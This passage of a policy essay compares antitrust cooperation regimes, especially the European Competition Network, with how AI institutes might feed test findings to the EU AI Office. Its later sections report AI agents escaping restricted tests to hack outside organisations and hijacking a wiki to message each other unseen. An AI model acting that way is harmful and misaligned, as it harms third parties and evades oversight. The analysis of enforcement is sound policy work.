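Shen (2023), in *Rethinking Decentralized Antitrust Regimes*, argues that this problem will grow as more countries become able to enforce their laws against multinationals. Some of these countries also consider employment, industrial policy or the survival of small firms. Shen wants the United States to support closer coordination of very large mergers while it still has enough influence to shape the rules. But smaller countries have less power over multinationals, because a company can threaten to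 leave their markets. Anderson and colleagues note that only jurisdictions with large economies and capable authorities can block a global merger in practice.

The Activision case shows that a medium-sized economy can influence a deal well beyond its borders. Microsoft gave up streaming rights for most of the world to satisfy the CMA, after the Commission had accepted a milder remedy. But the strictest authority has less influence over conduct that a company can vary from country to country. Microsoft sold the version of Windows without its media player in Europe, where few customers bought it, and kept the ordinary version elsewhere. Cases about product design may therefore end with different rules in different places.

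### What networks can be expected to do

The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter made an influential case for networks of officials in the early 2000s. In *A New World Order*, she argued that such networks work by persuasion. Officials exchange information, train each other and develop common standards, then use the legal powers they already have at home. Their rules may converge, or they may choose to keep different ones after learning the reasons for other countries' approaches, which she called "informed divergence". She also expected some conflicts to strengthen trust in the long run.

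Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a professor of international law, challenged the optimism about networks in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*. In a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, he explained that regulators answer to national legislatures, courts and interest groups, so they can't simply pursue what would be best for the world. They usually lack the authority to trade a concession in another policy area for agreement. If their interests conflict, they may settle for a vague standard or accept the preference of the most powerful country. A network can also do little to detect or punish members that later break an agreement.

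His own examples included the ICN, which he thought had helped reduce differences in merger procedure. He contrasted it with the Basel Committee, a network of banking supervisors. The committee's capital rules made banks safer in the early 1990s, but banks gradually persuaded national regulators to apply them more loosely, and the committee could do little about it.

David Zaring replied in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* that critics should compare networks with the alternatives, since treaties also suffer from poor compliance and large international organisations can become slow and inactive. He considered coordination valuable in itself, arguing that people sign most contracts because both sides expect to benefit. He gave networks "two cheers", but accepted that they had contributed almost nothing to the response to the financial crisis then under way.

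A simple game illustrates Verdier's idea of a coordination problem. Suppose the US agency and the European Commission both want merging companies to sell a factory and must choose between two equally good buyers, X and Y. The first number in each cell is the US agency's payoff and the second is the Commission's.

| Coordination | Commission chooses X | Commission chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **US agency chooses X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
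| **US agency chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The agencies only need to talk, because neither side gains by breaking the agreement they reach. The same is true of the common rules in Bradford's analysis.

Suppose a merger would benefit the United States, where the companies are based, but raise prices in Europe. It can go ahead only if both the US and European authorities clear it.

| Distributive conflict | Commission clears | Commission prohibits |
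|---|---|---|
| **US agency clears** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **US agency prohibits** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Commission will prohibit the merger because Europe would otherwise lose. Discussion can't change that decision if both sides already understand the payoffs. A remedy could change it, for example by lowering the American gain to 2 and turning the European loss into a gain of 1. Both sides would then prefer a conditional clearance to a prohibition. If the companies can't offer such a remedy, the agencies can't resolve the conflict, because they have no power to offer trade concessions of the kind Guzman proposed.

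The Boeing case fits the second table fairly well. The American government wanted a stronger defence industry, Europe wanted to preserve competition for Airbus, and Boeing's concessions made an agreement possible. The tariff threats of 2025 also support Verdier, because agreement between specialised agencies did not bind their political leaders. European and American enforcers had come to similar conclusions about Google's advertising business, but the American president saw the fine as a loss for an American company.

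General Electric and Activision don't fit either table as neatly. In both cases the authorities wanted to protect customers in cross-border markets, but they made different predictions. The American officials thought competitors would survive General Electric's discounts, and the CMA doubted Microsoft's licences would work for ten years. Each side could fully understand the other's argument and still think it wrong. Slaughter's idea of informed divergence describes these cases better than a conflict of interests does.

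Her hope that conflict could be useful also has some support. American and European officials already had a joint working group on mergers in 2001, and after the General Electric decision they used it to compare their views on mergers between companies with complementary products. In October 2002 they published best practices for cases where both sides were reviewing the same merger. But the Commission also lost three merger cases in the EU's courts that year, which gave it a strong reason to improve its economic analysis whatever the Americans thought. The network probably still helped officials decide what to change.

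The record therefore supports Verdier on what networks can't settle and Zaring on how useful they are otherwise. *Global Competition Law Beyond Treaties* (Soesabdo, Toha and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that unequal resources and the lack of binding authority limit antitrust networks, but that improving them is more realistic than negotiating a global treaty. Officials in these networks have coordinated remedies and timetables in hundreds of ordinary cases. In the few cases where they couldn't agree, each authority used its own legal powers, and companies had to satisfy the strictest one or give up the deal.

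## What binding law adds in the European Competition Network

Officials could not settle the clashes over Boeing and General Electric because neither side had authority over the other. In the European Competition Network (ECN), the European Commission is a central authority that can take cases away from the other members, the national competition authorities of the EU's 27 member countries. The Commission and the national authorities all enforce the same treaty provisions. Article 101 bans agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the two articles mean.

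### How the EU came to share enforcement

The six founding members of the European Community had no common approach to competition law, which made it hard for them to agree on who should enforce the treaty's rules. Lucey explains that they chose the Commission because they believed this would limit political interference by national governments. They adopted the enforcement rules in 1962, five years after signing the treaty. They did not agree on common merger control until the late 1980s, after decades of discussion.

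For about 40 years the Commission did most of the antitrust enforcement, partly because only it could exempt a restrictive agreement whose benefits outweighed its harm. National authorities gained that power on 1 May 2004 under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003).

### What Regulation 1/2003 requires

When a national authority applies its own competition law to an agreement that may affect trade between EU countries, it must also apply Article 101. It can't use national law to prohibit an agreement that Article 101 allows. Countries can be stricter about what a company does on its own. Comte reported in *EU countries defend power to hit abusive companies that don't dominate market* (2025) that authorities in France, Germany and Austria, for instance, want to keep their power to penalise non-dominant companies that abuse smaller rivals, although authorities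 have seldom used it in recent years.

An authority must notify the Commission in writing before or soon after its first formal investigative step, such as a raid. It must also send the Commission a summary of the case and the planned decision at least 30 days before it orders a company to end an infringement or accepts the company's commitments. The Commission can forward this material to the other authorities. The 30-day rule doesn't cover decisions to close a case without action, so other authorities may get no warning of them.

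In return, the Commission must send national authorities the most important documents from its own cases and consult a committee of their representatives before it decides. It must take "utmost account" of the committee's opinion but can depart from it.

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004) gives guidance on dividing up cases, for which the regulation has no fixed formula. An authority is well placed to take a case if the conduct has substantial effects in its country and it can stop the whole infringement and collect the evidence. The Commission is particularly well placed when the conduct affects more than three countries. If two authorities have the same case, either may suspend its proceedings because the other is acting, but neither has to.

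The Commission can take over a case by opening formal proceedings, after which national authorities can no longer apply Articles 101 and 102 to it. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first. In a 2021 ruling on the phone company Slovak Telekom, the Court of Justice limited this effect to the company, conduct, markets and period covered by the Commission's proceedings. Once the Commission has decided a case, national authorities can't contradict its decision.

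By the time of its 2009 review of the regulation, the Commission had received more than 300 planned decisions from national authorities and had never taken over a case to prevent an inconsistent decision. Its power to do so may still have influenced some of those decisions, because officials knew about it when they drafted them.

The Commission can also leave part of a case to a national authority. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's restrictions on competing AI assistants in WhatsApp but excluded Italy, where the national authority already had a case and ordered interim measures later that month. The Commission issued its own interim order in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026).

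### How evidence moves between two authorities

Article 12 of the regulation allows the network's authorities to give each other confidential information and use it as evidence without the company's consent. Outside the network, second-generation agreements allow the same for a few countries.

In a hypothetical case, country A's authority raids a maker of window glass that it suspects of fixing prices. Officials find emails in which managers also agree on prices in country B. A's authority can send the emails to B's authority, which must then meet several conditions.

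| Issue | What B's authority can do |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It can use the emails as evidence to enforce Article 101 or 102, but not in a tax case or a national merger review. |
| Subject | It can use them against the glass cartel, but not to prove a separate cartel in window frames. |
| National law | It can apply B's competition law alongside EU law in the same case, provided the outcome is the same. |
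| Penalties for managers | It can penalise managers if A's law has similar penalties. Otherwise, A must have protected their rights of defence as well as B's rules would, and B can't use the emails to send anyone to prison. |
| Planned decision | It must inform the Commission at least 30 days before ordering the company to stop. |
| Earlier decisions | It can't contradict a Commission decision on the same cartel. |

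If A's authority obtained the emails because a cartel member confessed to get leniency, the Commission's notice generally also requires that company's consent before A sends them. A doesn't need consent if the company has also applied for leniency in B for the same infringement, or if B's authority promises in writing not to use the material to penalise the company. So even with binding law, the network keeps some of the protection that makes companies willing to confess.

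In October 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a country can require its competition authority to give leniency statements to criminal prosecutors, provided this doesn't undermine the leniency programme. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) explains that the people under investigation can then see the statements to defend themselves, but customers seeking damages can't.

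### The 2019 directive on minimum powers

The authorities shared a law, but not all of them had the means to enforce it. The Commission's ten-year review of the regulation found several weaknesses, and the Commission then proposed what became Directive 2019/1, known as ECN+. Member states had to write it into national law by 4 February 2021.

Under the directive, governments can't instruct an authority how to handle a case or dismiss its leaders for doing their jobs properly. The European Commission lists further guarantees, including adequate staff and money, the power to collect digital evidence from phones, and effective leniency programmes. The maximum fine must be at least 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Authorities must also help one another collect fines, so a company can't avoid paying by keeping its assets in another country.

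The directive requires that every authority be able to order interim measures when waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm to competition, according to its text in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)394* (2024). Having this power doesn't guarantee that authorities will use it equally. The Commission's evaluation found that authorities with lighter procedures tended to use interim measures more often, according to riskcompliance.biz's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework*.

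The Court of Justice can override national rules that hinder enforcement of EU competition law. Italian law gave the competition authority 90 days to open a case after it learned the essential facts, and courts could annul its final decision if it started late. In January 2025 the Court ruled in *Caronte & Tourist* that EU law did not allow such a limit in a case like the one before it. The ICN could only have recommended that Italy change the rule.

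### How much work goes through the network

National authorities and the Commission opened 154 new investigations in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026). National authorities notified 71 planned decisions that year, and the network held 37 meetings. Comparing the number of investigations with the number of planned decisions doesn't show how many investigations fail, because many of the planned decisions came from investigations opened in earlier years.

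By September 2024 the European Commission had counted more than 1,650 decisions since 2004, more than 85% of them by national authorities. For 2004 to 2021 it had put their share at more than 90%. These counts may not be exact. For its national figures, the Commission's ten-year review used the drafts that authorities had sent in, and an authority can change or drop a draft. But national authorities clearly do most of the enforcement, and the Commission could hardly do it all alone.

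The Commission also estimates that its own and national enforcement together saved customers €18–30 billion a year between 2020 and 2024. The estimate is based on a simplified method and doesn't show how much authorities would have achieved without the network.

### Why authorities disagreed about hotel prices

Booking.com and similar sites, which earn a commission when a traveller books a room, used to include price parity clauses in their contracts with hotels. A wide clause barred a hotel from offering a room for less anywhere else. A narrow clause let it charge less on a competing booking site but not on its own website.

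In April 2015 the French, Italian and Swedish authorities accepted Booking.com's commitment to replace its wide clauses with narrow ones. The Commission had coordinated their work, and the company soon made the same change across Europe. One argument for narrow clauses was that without them, travellers might find a hotel on Booking.com and then book more cheaply on the hotel's own website, leaving Booking.com unpaid.

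That December Germany's authority banned Booking.com's narrow clauses too. It reasoned that a hotel has little incentive to lower its price on a competing site if it can't match that price on its own website, so a new booking site would struggle to attract travellers even if it charged hotels a lower commission. A German appeals court overturned the ban in 2019, but the Federal Court of Justice restored it in 2021. Booking.com had continued to grow in Germany without the clauses, which weakened the argument that it needed them.

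The French, Italian and Swedish authorities thus accepted the same clause that the German authority banned, although all four had applied Article 101. The regulation did not prevent this, because it bars national authorities only from contradicting the Commission, which had not adopted a decision of its own. The German ban also did not strictly contradict the other three authorities, because they had accepted commitments without ruling that narrow clauses were legal.

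National parliaments added to the differences. France banned all such clauses by law in August 2015, less than four months after its authority had accepted the narrow ones, and Austria, Italy and Belgium later did the same. The regulation allows national laws that mainly pursue a different aim from competition law, such as fairness in contracts.

In 2016 the Commission and ten national authorities surveyed hotels about the changes. Many hotels did not know that their contracts had changed, which made it hard to compare the two approaches. The Court of Justice ruled on the clauses in September 2024, after a Dutch court asked for guidance. It held that neither kind was objectively necessary for a booking site to operate, so neither fell outside Article 101 on that ground. By then Booking.com was dropping the clauses across the EU because of the Digital Markets Act.

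Hotels and booking sites faced different rules in different countries for about nine years. But the disagreement also produced useful evidence of how Booking.com fared without narrow clauses, because Germany did not follow the others.

### When two authorities punish the same conduct

EU law prohibits punishing someone twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice explained how this applies to competition cases in two judgments on 22 March 2022.

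*bpost* concerned a Belgian postal company's discounts. The postal regulator fined the company €2.3 million for discrimination in 2011, and the competition authority fined it about €37.4 million the following year for abusing a dominant position. A court later annulled the regulator's fine. The Court of Justice held that the protection against double jeopardy applies when the facts are the same, even if the laws are different. A second penalty is still possible if the two laws pursue different aims, clear rules make both proceedings foreseeable, the authorities coordinate the proceedings closely and conduct them at about the same time, and the total penalty is proportionate.

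The ECN's rules could not have prevented that duplication, because the postal regulator was not a member. The judgment made coordination between agencies a legal condition for a second fine.

In *Nordzucker*, two members of the network, the German and Austrian authorities, had pursued the same sugar producers, partly over a 2006 telephone call about the Austrian market. Germany's authority had already fined one of the producers, Südzucker, and an Austrian court refused to penalise the call again. The Court of Justice ruled that Austria could act only if the German decision had not already punished the cartel's effects in Austria. It also held that this limit could protect a company that had escaped a fine through leniency.

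In the invented glass case, suppose the cartel sold €60 million of glass in A and €40 million in B. If A's authority punished only the effects in A and based its fine on €60 million, B's authority could still fine the company for the harm in B. If A's authority punished the effects in both countries and based its fine on the full €100 million, B's authority could not fine it again. Authorities therefore need to agree early on which territory each decision will cover.

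### Plans to revise the rules

The European Commission finished evaluating the regulation in September 2024. In *EU Antitrust procedural rules*, it described its experience of parallel enforcement as "overwhelmingly positive", though it was partly judging its own work. It also wanted to avoid unnecessary parallel investigations and improve how EU and national competition laws fit together.

The European Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 and planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). Member countries would not agree on the text before 2027, so the 2003 rules still apply.

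### Which features can work separately

Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 lets national competition authorities exchange confidential evidence in cartel cases, but the regulation doesn't cover national merger reviews, a gap that Carovano calls the "merger lacuna". To exchange confidential merger files, the same officials generally need a waiver from the companies. They know each other equally well in both kinds of case, so trust alone can't replace legal authority to share evidence.

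Authorities don't need identical laws to share evidence through a gateway, as the agreement between the United States and Australia shows. But a gateway is easier to use when both authorities apply the same law. If they are trying to prove the same infringement, they can readily tell whether evidence is relevant and whether the recipient is using it for the permitted purpose.

Authorities can also exchange evidence without having equal powers, as they did in the ECN for almost 17 years before the deadline for implementing the 2019 directive on minimum powers. But an authority that can't impose a meaningful fine gains less from the evidence it receives. Countries outside the EU could each legislate for similar powers, though no common court would enforce their commitments.

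Agencies that apply the same law can still reach different decisions, as the hotel cases showed. The Commission could have taken over the cases but didn't. Courts eventually clarified the law, but only after companies had faced years of conflicting rules.

A tie-breaker is the hardest feature to adopt without the others. An outside body could decide which agency leads a case even if the agencies' laws differ, but it would need common rules to decide which agency is right. AI institutes have no common statute for it to apply, and the cooperation rules in the EU's AI Act bind only authorities inside the EU. Governments would also have to trust the body enough to give up control of their own cases.

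## Whether AI institutes' findings can support enforcement abroad

Although AI institutes have no shared law to enforce, they could pass findings to the EU AI Office, the only body in their network that can itself fine a developer. Any enforcement would depend on the Office's powers and on what the institute was allowed to share.

### What the AI Office can demand from developers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts outside human control.

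*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office's powers increase in steps. The Office can ask a developer for documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, or an expert panel has raised an alert about the model, the Office can test the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

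The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that a developer can be liable just for refusing an information request.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how testers get access to a model. The European Commission can ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it), and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose limits that seriously hinder the test, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that it doesn't learn which questions the testers asked.

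In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and the developer appears to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping the model off the market, which is the closest equivalent in AI to blocking a merger.

The Office has few people for this work. Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Christoph cited a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that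 at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Amendments to the Act in 2026 added to the Office's workload by making it solely responsible for many AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model (Council of the EU, 2026). They also require the EU to give the Office adequate resources. In the meantime, a tip from an experienced institute about where to look could save a small team a lot of time.

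### The first requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls its "first tool of choice", but it used its formal powers within weeks. Virkkunen said on 26 August that the Commission had sent its first requests for information that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that dozens of companies had received requests, probably in the same round.

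More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

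In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. They would be the first under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

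### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused trouble during the companies' own tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such tests. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) noted that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. A developer can argue that it never meant to test anything in the real world, but the organisation whose systems the agent entered would reasonably reply that the test took place there.

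A second argument is about which model was responsible. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said an internal research model it had never released was chiefly responsible for its best-known incident, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

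*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argued that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers might not have to report similar ones in future. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) took a broader view, under which the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The Commission's guidance gives this view some support. Once a company realises that a model still in development belongs in the most advanced class, it has to inform the Commission, so at least one duty begins before release. The power to keep a model off the market also suggests that the Commission expects to act early, although a procedural regulation can't widen the Act itself.

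Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that the Commission considers its existing rules sufficient, while legal experts question how far they reach. Their reach matters for AI institutes because much of the institutes' most valuable work is on unreleased models. On a narrow reading of the rules, the Office might have no infringement to pursue until a model launches, so a finding from a pre-release test could warn it about the model but not yet support a case.

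### How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with restricted internet access, but they found a way to get online.

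Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about the timing.

On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Commission officials said the same day that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

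Australia waited longest for news, with its government not hearing until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia belongs to the AI institutes' network, but membership does not appear to have brought the news any sooner.

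In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts in two months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report, but a spokesperson would not say when.

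No AI institute is known to have detected any of these incidents. Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, researchers found the wiki, and the public learned the rest from the developers. Better rules for sharing evidence between governments would not have helped much, because no government had evidence to share for most of that time.

Governments could handle notice of an AI incident separately from evidence about it, as the 1991 agreement between the United States and the European Commission does for antitrust cases. A notice could give the date, the organisation affected and a contact at the developer without revealing trade secrets. The affected government could then start protecting its systems while lawyers argued about whether the evidence could be shared.

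### New duties to report incidents

In the EU, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Those that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki incident doesn't fit easily into either category, because nobody has shown measurable harm.

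With a five-day reporting rule, Australia would probably have learned of the Medicare breach much sooner. Even if the breach happened as late as 30 June and the government heard as early as 1 September, the gap was 63 days. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, so the rule would have helped only once OpenAI knew of the breach.

President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Since most leading developers are American, the US government could come to know more about these incidents than any other government. Australia would benefit only if American officials passed on reports about Australian systems.

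After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced that it had agreed with China on a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China isn't in the AI institutes' network, and its laws are very different from American ones, but the two rivals evidently see a use for warning each other. Such a channel is better suited to warnings than to evidence, since neither side would want to give the other a detailed account of how its models fail.

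### Confidential information under the AI Act

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials who apply the Act must keep what they learn confidential. Recital 167 gives the reasons, which include protecting trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. The duty doesn't stop the European Commission and EU member states from exchanging information and warnings among themselves.

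Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the full wording. The 2026 amendments left this article unchanged. Neither the Commission nor any member state appears to have announced such an arrangement by early December 2026, although one could exist without much publicity.

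Even with an arrangement, the term "regulatory authorities" might exclude the British and American institutes, which test the most models but are not regulators. The EU could interpret the term broadly, or the British government could name a body with regulatory powers to receive material on its institute's behalf. Article 78(5) concerns what the EU sends out more than what an institute may send in, but an institute that can never receive confidential information in return has less reason to provide any.

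The amendments also bar the Office from using information it collects while supervising AI products for anything other than the purposes of the Act. This limit doesn't cover the general-purpose models underlying those products. Even if it did, it wouldn't reassure a developer worried about being fined, because fining developers is one of the Act's purposes.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the AI Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. Competitors can copy what a company publishes, whereas officials bound by secrecy rules are much less likely to leak it. This is a good argument for giving regulators more information, but it does not address developers' other worry, that the regulator itself will use it.

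### A British finding about an American model

Suppose an American developer gives the British institute access to a new model before launch, on condition that the results stay confidential. The institute discovers that a short series of messages can make the model help with attacks on hospital networks. It tells the developer, which fixes only part of the problem and starts selling the model in the EU a month later. The developer tells the AI Office in its documents that its safeguards reliably stop such requests. The institute's finding is now relevant to enforcement because it contradicts that claim.

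Today the institute can't send its report to Brussels without breaking the terms on which it got the model. It can still publish general research, which EU officials read. A document from the Council of the EU cites the institute's work on how quickly models are becoming able to complete long hacking tasks without help. The Office might learn from such research that safeguards against hacking deserve attention, but not that this model's safeguards fail.

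The Office could get the finding from the developer instead. It has already asked companies what access they give outside evaluators and how they respond to recommendations. If it asked this developer for every outside assessment of the model, the developer would have to hand over the British report or risk a fine. The institute's promise of confidentiality therefore protects the developer less than it seems to. A cautious developer might ask the institute to report unfavorable findings orally, much as cartel members prefer to confess orally.

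The expert panel offers another route. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel's 60 independent specialists advise the Office and can, by simple majority, issue an alert that allows the Office to request information, test a model and require changes. The European Commission recorded that the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. If the institute or an academic team published enough evidence of a problem after launch, the panel could act on that evidence without seeing the confidential report.

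If the developer granted a waiver, the institute could send the report directly. The developer might limit the waiver to a summary or forbid the report's use in a penalty case. Here it would probably refuse any waiver, because the report shows that the developer misinformed a regulator.

In a Commission penalty case, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see every document in the file without redactions. Anyone who gives the Commission documents voluntarily is taken to agree to this. Even if the developer and the British institute were willing to cooperate, the institute might therefore have to reveal tests that it wanted to keep secret from the developer, although the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances.

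A second-generation agreement would let the institute send the report without the developer's consent. Britain would probably need a new statute to give the institute this power, and the EU would need an arrangement under Article 78(5) to send material back. Antitrust versions of these agreements often exclude leniency material. If this one similarly excluded what developers disclose voluntarily, it would cover almost nothing the British institute learns before a launch.

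Under rules like those of the European Competition Network, the British institute would tell the EU's AI Office when it started an investigation and could send its report as evidence. But those rules depend on a shared law, and Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It seems unlikely to adopt one that would satisfy the EU, given how cautious the 2026 competition agreement between them is.

| Rules in force | Can the institute send its full report? | Can the Office use the report in a penalty case? | Main obstacle |
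|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Not under the terms of access | Only if it gets the report from the developer | The institute's promise of confidentiality |
| Waiver | If the developer agrees | If the waiver allows it | The developer has most reason to refuse when the fault is serious |
| Second-generation agreement | Yes, unless the agreement excludes voluntary access | Yes, within agreed limits | New legislation in Britain |
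| ECN-style rules | Yes | Yes, for the same infringement | No shared AI law |

Whichever rules applied, the Office would be wise to repeat the test. The developer would challenge a foreign institute's figures, and small differences in method can change a score considerably. If the Office reproduced the failure on the version sold in Europe, it could rely on its own evidence in court instead of the British report.

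Methods are therefore valuable to enforcement, because the institute could show the Office how to test for this kind of failure without revealing its own result. Competition authorities can similarly plan same-day raids without exchanging much evidence. But a very specific suggestion could reveal what the institute had found in confidence, and a detailed jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks.

### Whether developers would stop volunteering

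The main objection to any of these arrangements is that developers would stop giving the British institute access to their models if its findings could lead to fines in Brussels. The institute would then find fewer faults and have less to share with the Office.

An invented example shows when this would happen. A developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million. Voluntary testing is worth €5 million to the developer because the institute's experts help it improve the model. The model has a 10% chance of going on sale with a serious fault. The AI Office has a 30% chance of discovering the fault unaided and an 80% chance if the institute shares its findings. Once the Office knows, it has a 20% chance of imposing the maximum fine.

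If the developer refuses the test, its expected fine is

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 × €600 million = €3.6 million.

If the developer takes part and the institute shares everything, the probability of a fine rises from 0.30 to 0.80, and the expected fine rises by €6 million to €9.6 million. The developer refuses because this increase exceeds the €5 million benefit of taking part. The table shows how other rules would change its decision.

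| Rules | Expected fine if it refuses the test | Expected fine if it takes part | Extra cost of taking part | Does it take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute keeps findings secret | €3.6m | €3.6m | €0 | Yes |
| Institute shares findings | €3.6m | €9.6m | €6.0m | No |
| Sharing, with half the fine for developers that take part | €3.6m | €4.8m | €1.2m | Yes |
| Sharing, and the Office's own tests find 60% of faults | €7.2m | €9.6m | €2.4m | Yes |

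The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The developer would take part under all four sets of rules if testing were worth €7 million to it. A developer that fixes every serious fault before launch has little to fear under any of these rules, so sharing findings would mostly deter developers that expect to launch with known problems.

Compulsory access weakens the objection, as in the last row, because a developer gains less by avoiding the British institute if the AI Office will test the model anyway. But the Office would have to find faults often enough to be a credible alternative. With about 40 people in its safety unit, it may not be able to examine every major model as thoroughly as the British institute can. Compulsion is also weakest before launch, when the Act may not fully apply. A developer can also comply with the law without volunteering the advice that helps testers get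 the best performance out of a model.

The Office could instead promise not to use findings from voluntary tests against the developer. A promise that covered only the report would give the developer little protection, since the Office could read the report and then formally demand the same facts. A promise that also covered facts obtained this way could stop the Office from acting on a known danger to hospitals. A better rule would let the Office use a shared finding to demand a repair or withdraw the model, but allow a fine only if the Office discovered the fault independently. Some guilty developers would escape fines, but the public would still get a safer model.

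The AI Office could support that rule by separating its testing staff from its enforcement staff. Testers would receive findings from abroad and pass them to enforcement staff only when there was a serious danger. Korea already has a similar division, but it would be harder to arrange inside the AI Office, because dividing such a small team would leave each half short of expertise. Developers would also want to know in advance who decides whether a danger is serious enough.

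Developers would themselves become a source of findings if they received credit for early disclosure. As with leniency for cartel members, a developer that reported a fault before the Office learned of it could expect a lower fine or none. Signatories of the EU's code of practice already get a little credit. Christoph noted that the Commission has promised them more trust and suggested that other developers should expect more requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, still received formal requests after volunteering documents that the Office judged insufficient. The Office would therefore presumably want a full and prompt account before it reduced a fine.

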